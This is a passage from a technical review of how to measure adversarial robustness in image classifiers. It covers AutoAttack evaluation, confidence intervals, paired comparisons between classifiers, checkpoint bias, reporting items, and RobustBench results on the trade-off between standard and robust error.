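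An evaluator who runs each attack separately on the whole test set, as AutoAttack's code allows, also has to combine the results image by image. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* defines its final figure as the minimum accuracy across several attacks. Taken literally, this is the result of the best single attack, which can find noticeably fewer errors than the attacks combined. Suppose a classifier labels all 100 test images correctly. One attack breaks 30 of them, and another breaks 25, including 5 that the first one missed. The best single attack gives a robust error of 30%, but the two together give 35%.

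### Sampling uncertainty

The 10,000 test images are a sample from all the images that the classifier might meet, and another sample would have given a slightly different robust error. If an attack finds errors for a share p of n randomly drawn images, the usual 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The leading CIFAR-10 classifier in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so its robust error p is 0.2629. The 95% confidence interval for p is ±0.9 percentage points with 10,000 images and ±2.7 points with 1,000. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images.

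With very few images, sampling uncertainty can hide the difference between a weak attack and a strong one. In a tutorial, Croce and colleagues run two untargeted APGD attacks on the classifier of Carmon and colleagues, using only 50 images, and get a robust accuracy of 52.0%. The full AutoAttack is stronger, yet it gives a higher robust accuracy, 59.53%, on the whole test set. The interval for 50 images is about ±14 points, and these 50 happened to be harder than average.

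The interval describes only the luck of drawing the test images. A larger test set does nothing about adversarial examples that the attack misses.

### Comparing two classifiers

The second-ranked classifier has a robust accuracy of 73.10%, 0.61 points less than the first. Each figure has an interval of ±0.9 points. If the two results came from separate sets of 10,000 images, the interval for their difference would be ±1.2 points, and a difference of 0.61 points would be too small to establish which classifier is more robust.

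Both results come from the same images, however, and this allows a sharper comparison. Images that both classifiers get right under attack, or that both get wrong, have no effect on the difference. Let b be the number of images on which only the first classifier resists, and c the number on which only the second does. The difference in robust accuracy and its 95% interval are approximately

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c)/n.

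Here b − c is 61. If b were 131 and c were 70, the interval would be 0.61 ± 0.28 points, which excludes zero. The interval excludes zero if the two classifiers disagree on fewer than about 970 images. They would disagree on about 3,900 if their errors were unrelated, but the second classifier is the first with MeanSparse layers added, so they probably agree on most images. The leaderboard publishes only the totals, but anyone can download both networks and count b and c. A paper that claims a small improvement should report both counts.

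A paired comparison does not correct for differences between attacks. The 73.10% figure comes from an attack adapted to MeanSparse and the 73.71% figure from the standard AutoAttack, so a few tenths of a point of the difference may reflect how much effort each evaluator put into the attack.

### Variation between training runs

Retraining the same architecture with another random seed gives a different robust error, and a larger test set does not reduce this variation. Someone who wants to use a particular trained network can ignore the variation, but it matters when comparing training methods, because a single run of each may reflect a lucky seed. In the unstable TRADES runs of Li and colleagues, robust error differed by almost ten points between seeds.

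Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, trains each network three times and reports the mean and standard deviation of its AutoAttack accuracy. Three runs are better than one, but they give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the robust accuracies were 50.1%, 50.4% and 50.7%, their standard deviation would be 0.3 points. With only three values, the 95% interval for the method's average accuracy would extend about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction, or ±0.75 points. This interval also leaves out the uncertainty from sampling the test images, because all three networks were tested on the same ones.

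### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers usually save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training images. The choice of checkpoint can greatly affect the robust error. Lin studies catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to PGD while still resisting the single-step attack. In one run with perturbations of 16/255, this happened in the ninth pass.

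Choosing an earlier checkpoint is sensible, but the choice should not use the test images. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints that all have a true robust accuracy of 70% and reports the best result. Each measurement on 10,000 images has a standard deviation of about 0.46 percentage points. If the measurements were independent, the best of the 20 would be about 0.9 points too high on average. Checkpoints from the same run make many of the same errors, so the real bias is smaller, but the reported accuracy is still too high on average. With 1,000 images, the bias would be about three times as large.

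The remedy is to set aside some training images, use them to choose the checkpoint, and run AutoAttack once on the test images. Even then, using a weak attack such as ten-step PGD to choose the checkpoint may favour one with masked gradients over one that is robust.

### What 0.031 leaves out

Many papers write ε as a decimal. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tests ten classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard, gives its setting as "ε = 0.031 (8/255)", but 8/255 is about 0.0314. Using 0.031 instead makes every ball slightly smaller, which can lower the robust error but cannot raise it.

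RobustBench marks seven CIFAR-10 entries for which ε was 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. One is the TRADES classifier of Zhang and colleagues, with a standard error of 15.08% and a robust error of 46.92%. The difference is 31.84 points, or about 4 points for each 1/255 of ε. If the error rises evenly with ε, using the full 8/255 would add about 0.4 points. This would lower the robust accuracy from 53.08% to about 52.7% and put the classifier below one by Qin and colleagues, which has 52.84% at 8/255 and is now ranked two places lower.

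The gap grows if the attacker must save the altered image as an ordinary file with whole-number values. A limit of 7.9 steps then allows only 7, and by the same rough estimate a full step makes a difference of about 4 points. Writing ε as a fraction, or with enough decimals, avoids the problem. The evaluation command in Croce and colleagues' instructions gives 4/255 as 0.0156862745.

### Cost and shortcuts

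The run in the log took 23.5 hours. Running time depends mostly on the network. For the same 1,000 images, Melis and colleagues needed 9 minutes with their PreActResNet-18 and 101 minutes with their vision transformer. Evaluators can save time by using fewer attacks, iterations or images.

Leaving out FAB and Square Attack would have saved 19.5 of the 23.5 hours in the log and missed one error in 10,000 images. Testing a random quarter of the images would have saved about as much time but widened the interval from ±0.9 to ±1.8 points. Dropping the two attacks is clearly the better choice on this network. On a network with masked gradients, however, it could underestimate robust error by ten points, whereas a smaller random sample is no more likely to underestimate the error than to overestimate it.

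*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses all three shortcuts. It omits FAB, runs 40 iterations instead of 100, and tests only a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR test images. It also doesn't specify whether the attack it calls "APGD-DLR" is targeted. Of the four CIFAR-10 networks in the paper's main table, one matches the RobustBench leaderboard and the other three are 0.4 to 0.6 points higher. Some or all of this excess may come from the choice of images, since a random quarter of the test set can easily differ from the whole by a point.

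The paper argues that the discrepancy does not affect its comparisons, because it attacks every network with the same settings. This is reasonable for ordinary adversarially trained networks, on which a shortened attack probably misses a similar share of errors. But the paper compares such networks with versions that have a new final stage, which it acknowledges has misleading gradients and sudden jumps. To compensate, it also attacks smoother substitutes for the classifier. For the leaderboard's top network, the new stage appears to raise robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%. A shortened attack may well miss more errors on the modified network than on the original, so the gain needs to be confirmed with longer attacks, including many restarts of Square Attack.

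How precise an evaluation needs to be depends on the claim. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested whether defences that stop attackers from reconstructing training images make a classifier less robust. They ran AutoAttack at ε = 0.031 on 1,024 images, which gives an interval of up to ±3.1 points. They estimate that each percentage point of protection lowers robust accuracy by between 0.31 and 5.4 points, depending on the size of the perturbation. One of their defences lowers the success of a reconstruction attack by 69 points, so even the smallest estimate implies a loss of more than 20 points. A sample of 1,024 images is large enough to detect a loss of that size, but too small to distinguish between the top models on RobustBench.

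A short run is also enough to reject a defence if APGD with cross-entropy alone finds a higher robust error than the best known attack has found on a competing network. Every valid adversarial example counts towards the robust error, so the remaining attacks can't lower it. Claiming that a defence is better requires the full ensemble, and usually an adaptive attack as well.

### What a report must state

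The guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) include a checklist of common flaws. They warn that the items are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a useless defence could satisfy all of them. A list of reporting items has the same limits, but it lets other people repeat the measurement. Publishing the trained network helps most, because others then don't have to rebuild it. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding a set of defences as evaluating them.

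A report on the two errors should include:

- the norm, ε as a fraction, and the range of the pixel values;
- the trained network, its preprocessing, and how the developers chose the checkpoint;
- the number of test images and how the evaluator selected them;
- the standard error and the robust error, both as shares of all the test images;
- the version of AutoAttack, with any change to its attacks, iterations or restarts;
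- the error after each attack, the largest perturbation, and any warnings from the code;
- the adaptive attacks that the evaluator tried, including those that failed;
- the sampling uncertainty and, for a comparison, the number of images on which only one of the classifiers resists;
- the number of training runs and the spread of their results, if the claim concerns a training method.

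## What does a reported pair of errors say about a classifier?

The April 2026 copy of RobustBench lists 99 CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the top-ranked classifier, a large WideResNet, with 300 million generated images and describe it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The table compares their network with an ordinarily trained network, the 2018 network by Madry and colleagues, and MixedNUTS, a 2024 system that combines an ordinary network with a robust one.

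| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.22% | 100% | 94.78% |
| Madry and colleagues | 12.86% | 55.96% | 43.10% |
| MixedNUTS | 4.81% | 30.29% | 25.48% |
| First place | 6.32% | 26.29% | 19.97% |

A newer network may have lower standard and robust errors than the leader. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a standard error of 4.24% and a robust error of 25.03% under AutoAttack. The April 2026 leaderboard doesn't include their network, and *VanillaBench* noted in July 2026 that the newest RobustBench entry dated from 2024. Wu and colleagues compared training settings by their results on the test images, which may make the reported errors slightly too low.

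Errors are much higher on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, the leading classifier on RobustBench has a standard error of 24.78% and a robust error of 57.34%. For ImageNet, RobustBench halves ε to 4/255. The 30 robust classifiers that *VanillaBench* took from that table have an average standard error of 26.88% and robust error of 53.31%. The best has a standard error of 21.20% and a robust error of 37.88%. The robust error is probably too low, because it comes from AutoAttack alone and the classifier uses MeanSparse. Adapted attacks found more errors than AutoAttack did on the MeanSparse networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

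### Why both numbers are needed

A classifier that returns "cat" for every image has a standard error and a robust error of 90% on CIFAR-10, because the test images are spread evenly over ten classes. Ranking by robust error alone would put this useless classifier above the ordinarily trained network and five of the defences on the leaderboard, and ranking by boundary error alone would put it first, since its standard and robust errors are equal.

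Two useful classifiers can also nearly match on one error and differ widely on the other. The networks ranked 18th and 19th have the same architecture and similar robust errors (36.11% and 36.62%), but their standard errors are 6.31% and 12.50%. The top-ranked network has almost the same standard error as the 18th, but its robust error is ten percentage points lower.

Which classifier is preferable depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share a of all images comes from an attacker who always finds an adversarial example if one exists. The classifier's overall error rate is then

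standard error + a × boundary error.

For the ordinarily trained network, this is 5.22% + 94.78% × a, and for the leader it is 6.32% + 19.97% × a. The leader makes fewer mistakes overall once a exceeds about 1.5%. MixedNUTS makes fewer mistakes than the leader as long as a is below about 27%. (This calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly, which they often aren't.)

### Does a lower robust error have to cost standard accuracy?

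In the alternating-strips example of Zhang and colleagues, no classifier can have both a standard error and a robust error near zero, because every ball contains points with different correct labels. Pang and colleagues' objection to the definition of robust error also applies to such balls. If the correct label is the same throughout each ball, a classifier that is right everywhere has zero standard error and zero robust error. Any trade-off on such data must come from the limits of the training data, the network or the training method.

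A toy problem by Cho and colleagues shows that a trade-off can also depend on how common the classes are. Each input consists of n numbers that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean +η in one class and −η in the other. The attacker can shift every number by ε. When the classes are equally common, the classifier that returns the sign of the sum minimises both errors, so there is no trade-off.

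When one class is five times as common as the other, the classifier with the lowest standard error no longer has the lowest robust error. The paper's formulas give the following values for n = 2, η = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Classifier with the lowest | Standard error | Robust error | Robust error on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard error | 5.3% | 15.8% | 44.5% |
| robust error | 7.0% | 13.8% | 66.7% |

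The attack makes the two classes harder to tell apart, so the second classifier relies more on one class being more common. This lowers its overall robust error by two points, but it misclassifies most images from the rare class.

On real images, robust training has so far raised standard error. *VanillaBench* compared 41 of the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with published results for ordinary networks of exactly the same architecture. The robust versions had a standard error 7.9 percentage points higher on average. Even the network by Wu and colleagues has a much higher standard error than the best ordinary classifier in that comparison, whose standard error is 0.50%. MixedNUTS has a lower standard error than the ordinary network in the first table, but that network is fairly small, so the comparison doesn't show that a classifier can be made robust without raising its standard error.

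However, more data can greatly lower both errors. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer with different mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs and images from a diffusion model. With photographs alone, its standard error was 22.84%, and its robust error under 40-step PGD was 43.15%. With 90% generated images, these errors fell to 5.60% and 26.23%. A larger network and longer training also helped. The next table gives results under AutoAttack, with the length of training in epochs (passes through a training set).

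| Network | Epochs | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 5.65% | 28.69% |
| ViT-L/2, larger | 2,000 | 5.25% | 27.83% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 5.08% | 27.48% |
| ViT-L/2, larger | 10,000 | 4.24% | 25.03% |

The TRADES loss has a weight, β, that is supposed to control the trade-off between standard and robust error. A higher β penalises the network more for changing its output under attack. But when Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, both errors rose, the standard error from 4.79% to 6.93% and the robust error from 28.78% to 29.31%.

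This does not prove that enough data would remove the trade-off. An ordinary network might also improve with the same extra images, so robust networks could still have higher standard error than ordinary ones even as both errors fall. For photographs at 8/255, the evidence suggests that much of the measured difference in standard error comes from too little data and imperfect training, but nobody has yet trained a robust network that avoids it entirely.

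### How low can the robust error go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict where progress would stop. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, in more than 200 runs. They then fitted formulas to the results. For images as good as real ones, one of the formulas takes the form

loss = A/Nˢ + B/Dᵗ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The constants A, B, E, s and t come from the fit. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E.

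The fit gave E = 0.48, which Bartoldson and colleagues convert to a robust error of about 10%. Reaching that error would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their record network. That is about 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time.

The formulas worked well over the range that Bartoldson and colleagues could test. They implied that, for the computation used to train it, the previous record holder was too large and had trained on too few images. A network with less than a third of its parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, lowered the robust error from 29.31% to 28.41%. But the predicted plateau comes from extrapolating the curve to about a billion times more computation, and only for WideResNets trained in one way. The transformer results don't contradict the prediction,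 since 25% is still far above the 10% plateau, but another architecture could have a different curve.

To find out what might cause a plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues studied the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the originals.

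People were right on about 64% of the attacked images, and each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower than on the originals. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 would reach 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network. For example, one attacked image of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. The other invalid images showed no clear object of the original class.

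So the usual assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 is too small to change what people see is false for some images. Attacks on robust networks seem especially likely to cause such a change. Most of the patterns that can fool an ordinary network but mean nothing to people don't work on a robust one, so the attack has to alter the object itself.

The 10% figure is a rough estimate of human error. It comes from only three members of one team and generously assumes that people make no mistakes on the other 7,371 images. Nobody searched each ball for the image most confusing to people, so human robust error, strictly defined, could be much higher. Some of the confusion may also come from the original photographs, since the network gets 632 of the 2,629 images wrong even without an attack.

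The human study also does not prove that no classifier can have a robust error below 10%. An error is unavoidable only if the balls around two images with different labels overlap, because a classifier can return only one label at a shared point. At ε = 8/255, the two images would have to differ by at most 16/255 in every colour value, and photographs of different objects will hardly ever be that similar. A classifier could therefore keep returning "horse" for a perturbed horse image in which people see something else, and this would count as correct when the robust error is calculated. The human study suggests a limit for classifiers that label images as people do, and a robust error below that limit would not obviously be an improvement.

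### What the pair leaves out

Robust errors at small values of ε may not predict the error at a larger one. Lin measured robust errors at several values of ε for a small network architecture with two training methods. With ten-step PGD training, the robust error under AutoAttack was 53.05% at 8/255, 66.70% at 12/255, 77.71% at 16/255 and 88.52% at 32/255. With FreeAT, a method that needs less computation, it was 59.77% at 8/255 and 71.96% at 12/255, but 100% at 16/255.

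**Other norms.** *Auto-ART* tested ten classifiers from the leaderboard and found that their robustness in the worst of several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than in a single norm. The exact gap is uncertain because the paper's list of the ten classifiers contains mistakes, such as crediting the fourth-place network to the wrong paper. A large gap is still plausible because the norms limit an attacker very differently.

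**Changes outside any norm ball.** Croce and colleagues tested four classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinarily trained network had an error of 25.6%, while three adversarially trained networks had errors of 61.2%, 68.9% (the classifier of Carmon and colleagues) and 78.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training. Croce and colleagues note that such training helps on average across all the types of damage in the collection that includes this fog.

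Two classifiers with almost the same standard and robust errors can differ in robust error on a single class. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 50 times as many training images as the rarest. Of the methods they compared, REAT gave a standard error of 31.66% and a robust error of 67.55%, and AT-BSL gave 31.57% and 67.73%. On the rarest class, their robust errors under 20-step PGD were 70.9% for REAT and 78.0% for AT-BSL. Plain adversarial training had a robust error of 99.0% on the rarest class and 70.7% overall.

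Robust error records only whether an image's nearest adversarial example is within the perturbation limit, not how far away it is. With a limit of 8/255, an image counts as an error whether that distance is 1/255 or 7/255, and as robust whether it is 9/255 or 90/255. The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge instead ranked defences by the average Euclidean size of the perturbation attackers needed to fool them. Zhang and colleagues won it with TRADES, beating the runner-up by 11.41%.

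The average distance to the nearest adversarial example can also mislead. Suppose that, for two images, these distances are 9/255 and 9/255 for classifier A, and 1/255 and 30/255 for classifier B. B has the larger average, 15.5/255, but at 8/255 it has one robust error and A has none. The best summary is a curve of robust error against ε, because the robust error at each ε is the share of images whose nearest adversarial example lies within that distance. If images that are already misclassified count as distance zero, the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε equals the average distance.

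### Is one fixed ε a good yardstick?

A fixed norm and ε make results comparable. Robust error fell from 55.96% in 2018 to 26.29% in 2024, and both figures refer to the same images and the same permitted changes. The test is also a minimum requirement that many defences fail. A network that mislabels most images after changes of 8/255 is hardly robust against attackers who may do more. RobustBench's developers also had practical reasons for starting with norm balls. According to an early version of its website, researchers had studied these most, and networks robust to such changes have uses outside security, including transfer learning and more interpretable models.

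But a larger network, more training data or more computation can also lower robust error on a fixed test. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) presents a fast training method for small networks. Its CIFAR-10 classifier has a robust error of 49.55%, 0.46 percentage points below the best earlier fast method. It would rank about 75th on the leaderboard, behind dozens of networks that had more parameters, more training images or both. Comparing training methods fairly requires the same network, data and amount of computation.

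The more serious objection is that a norm measures similarity differently from how people judge it. Fog leaves an object recognisable but changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, while some changes within 8/255 make a horse unrecognisable. This mismatch matters more as classifiers improve. For the network by Madry and colleagues, a few hundred invalid images would be a small part of 5,596 errors. For the leader, the 727 invalid images are more than a quarter of all errors, so a network could improve by a few points by keeping the original label when people would not.

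Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the test images that an attack can make invalid. This lowers their network's robust error from 26.29% to 20.51%, but the error had to fall because they removed only images that the network got wrong. A fair test would require people to check attacked images from many classifiers, including images on which the attacks failed.
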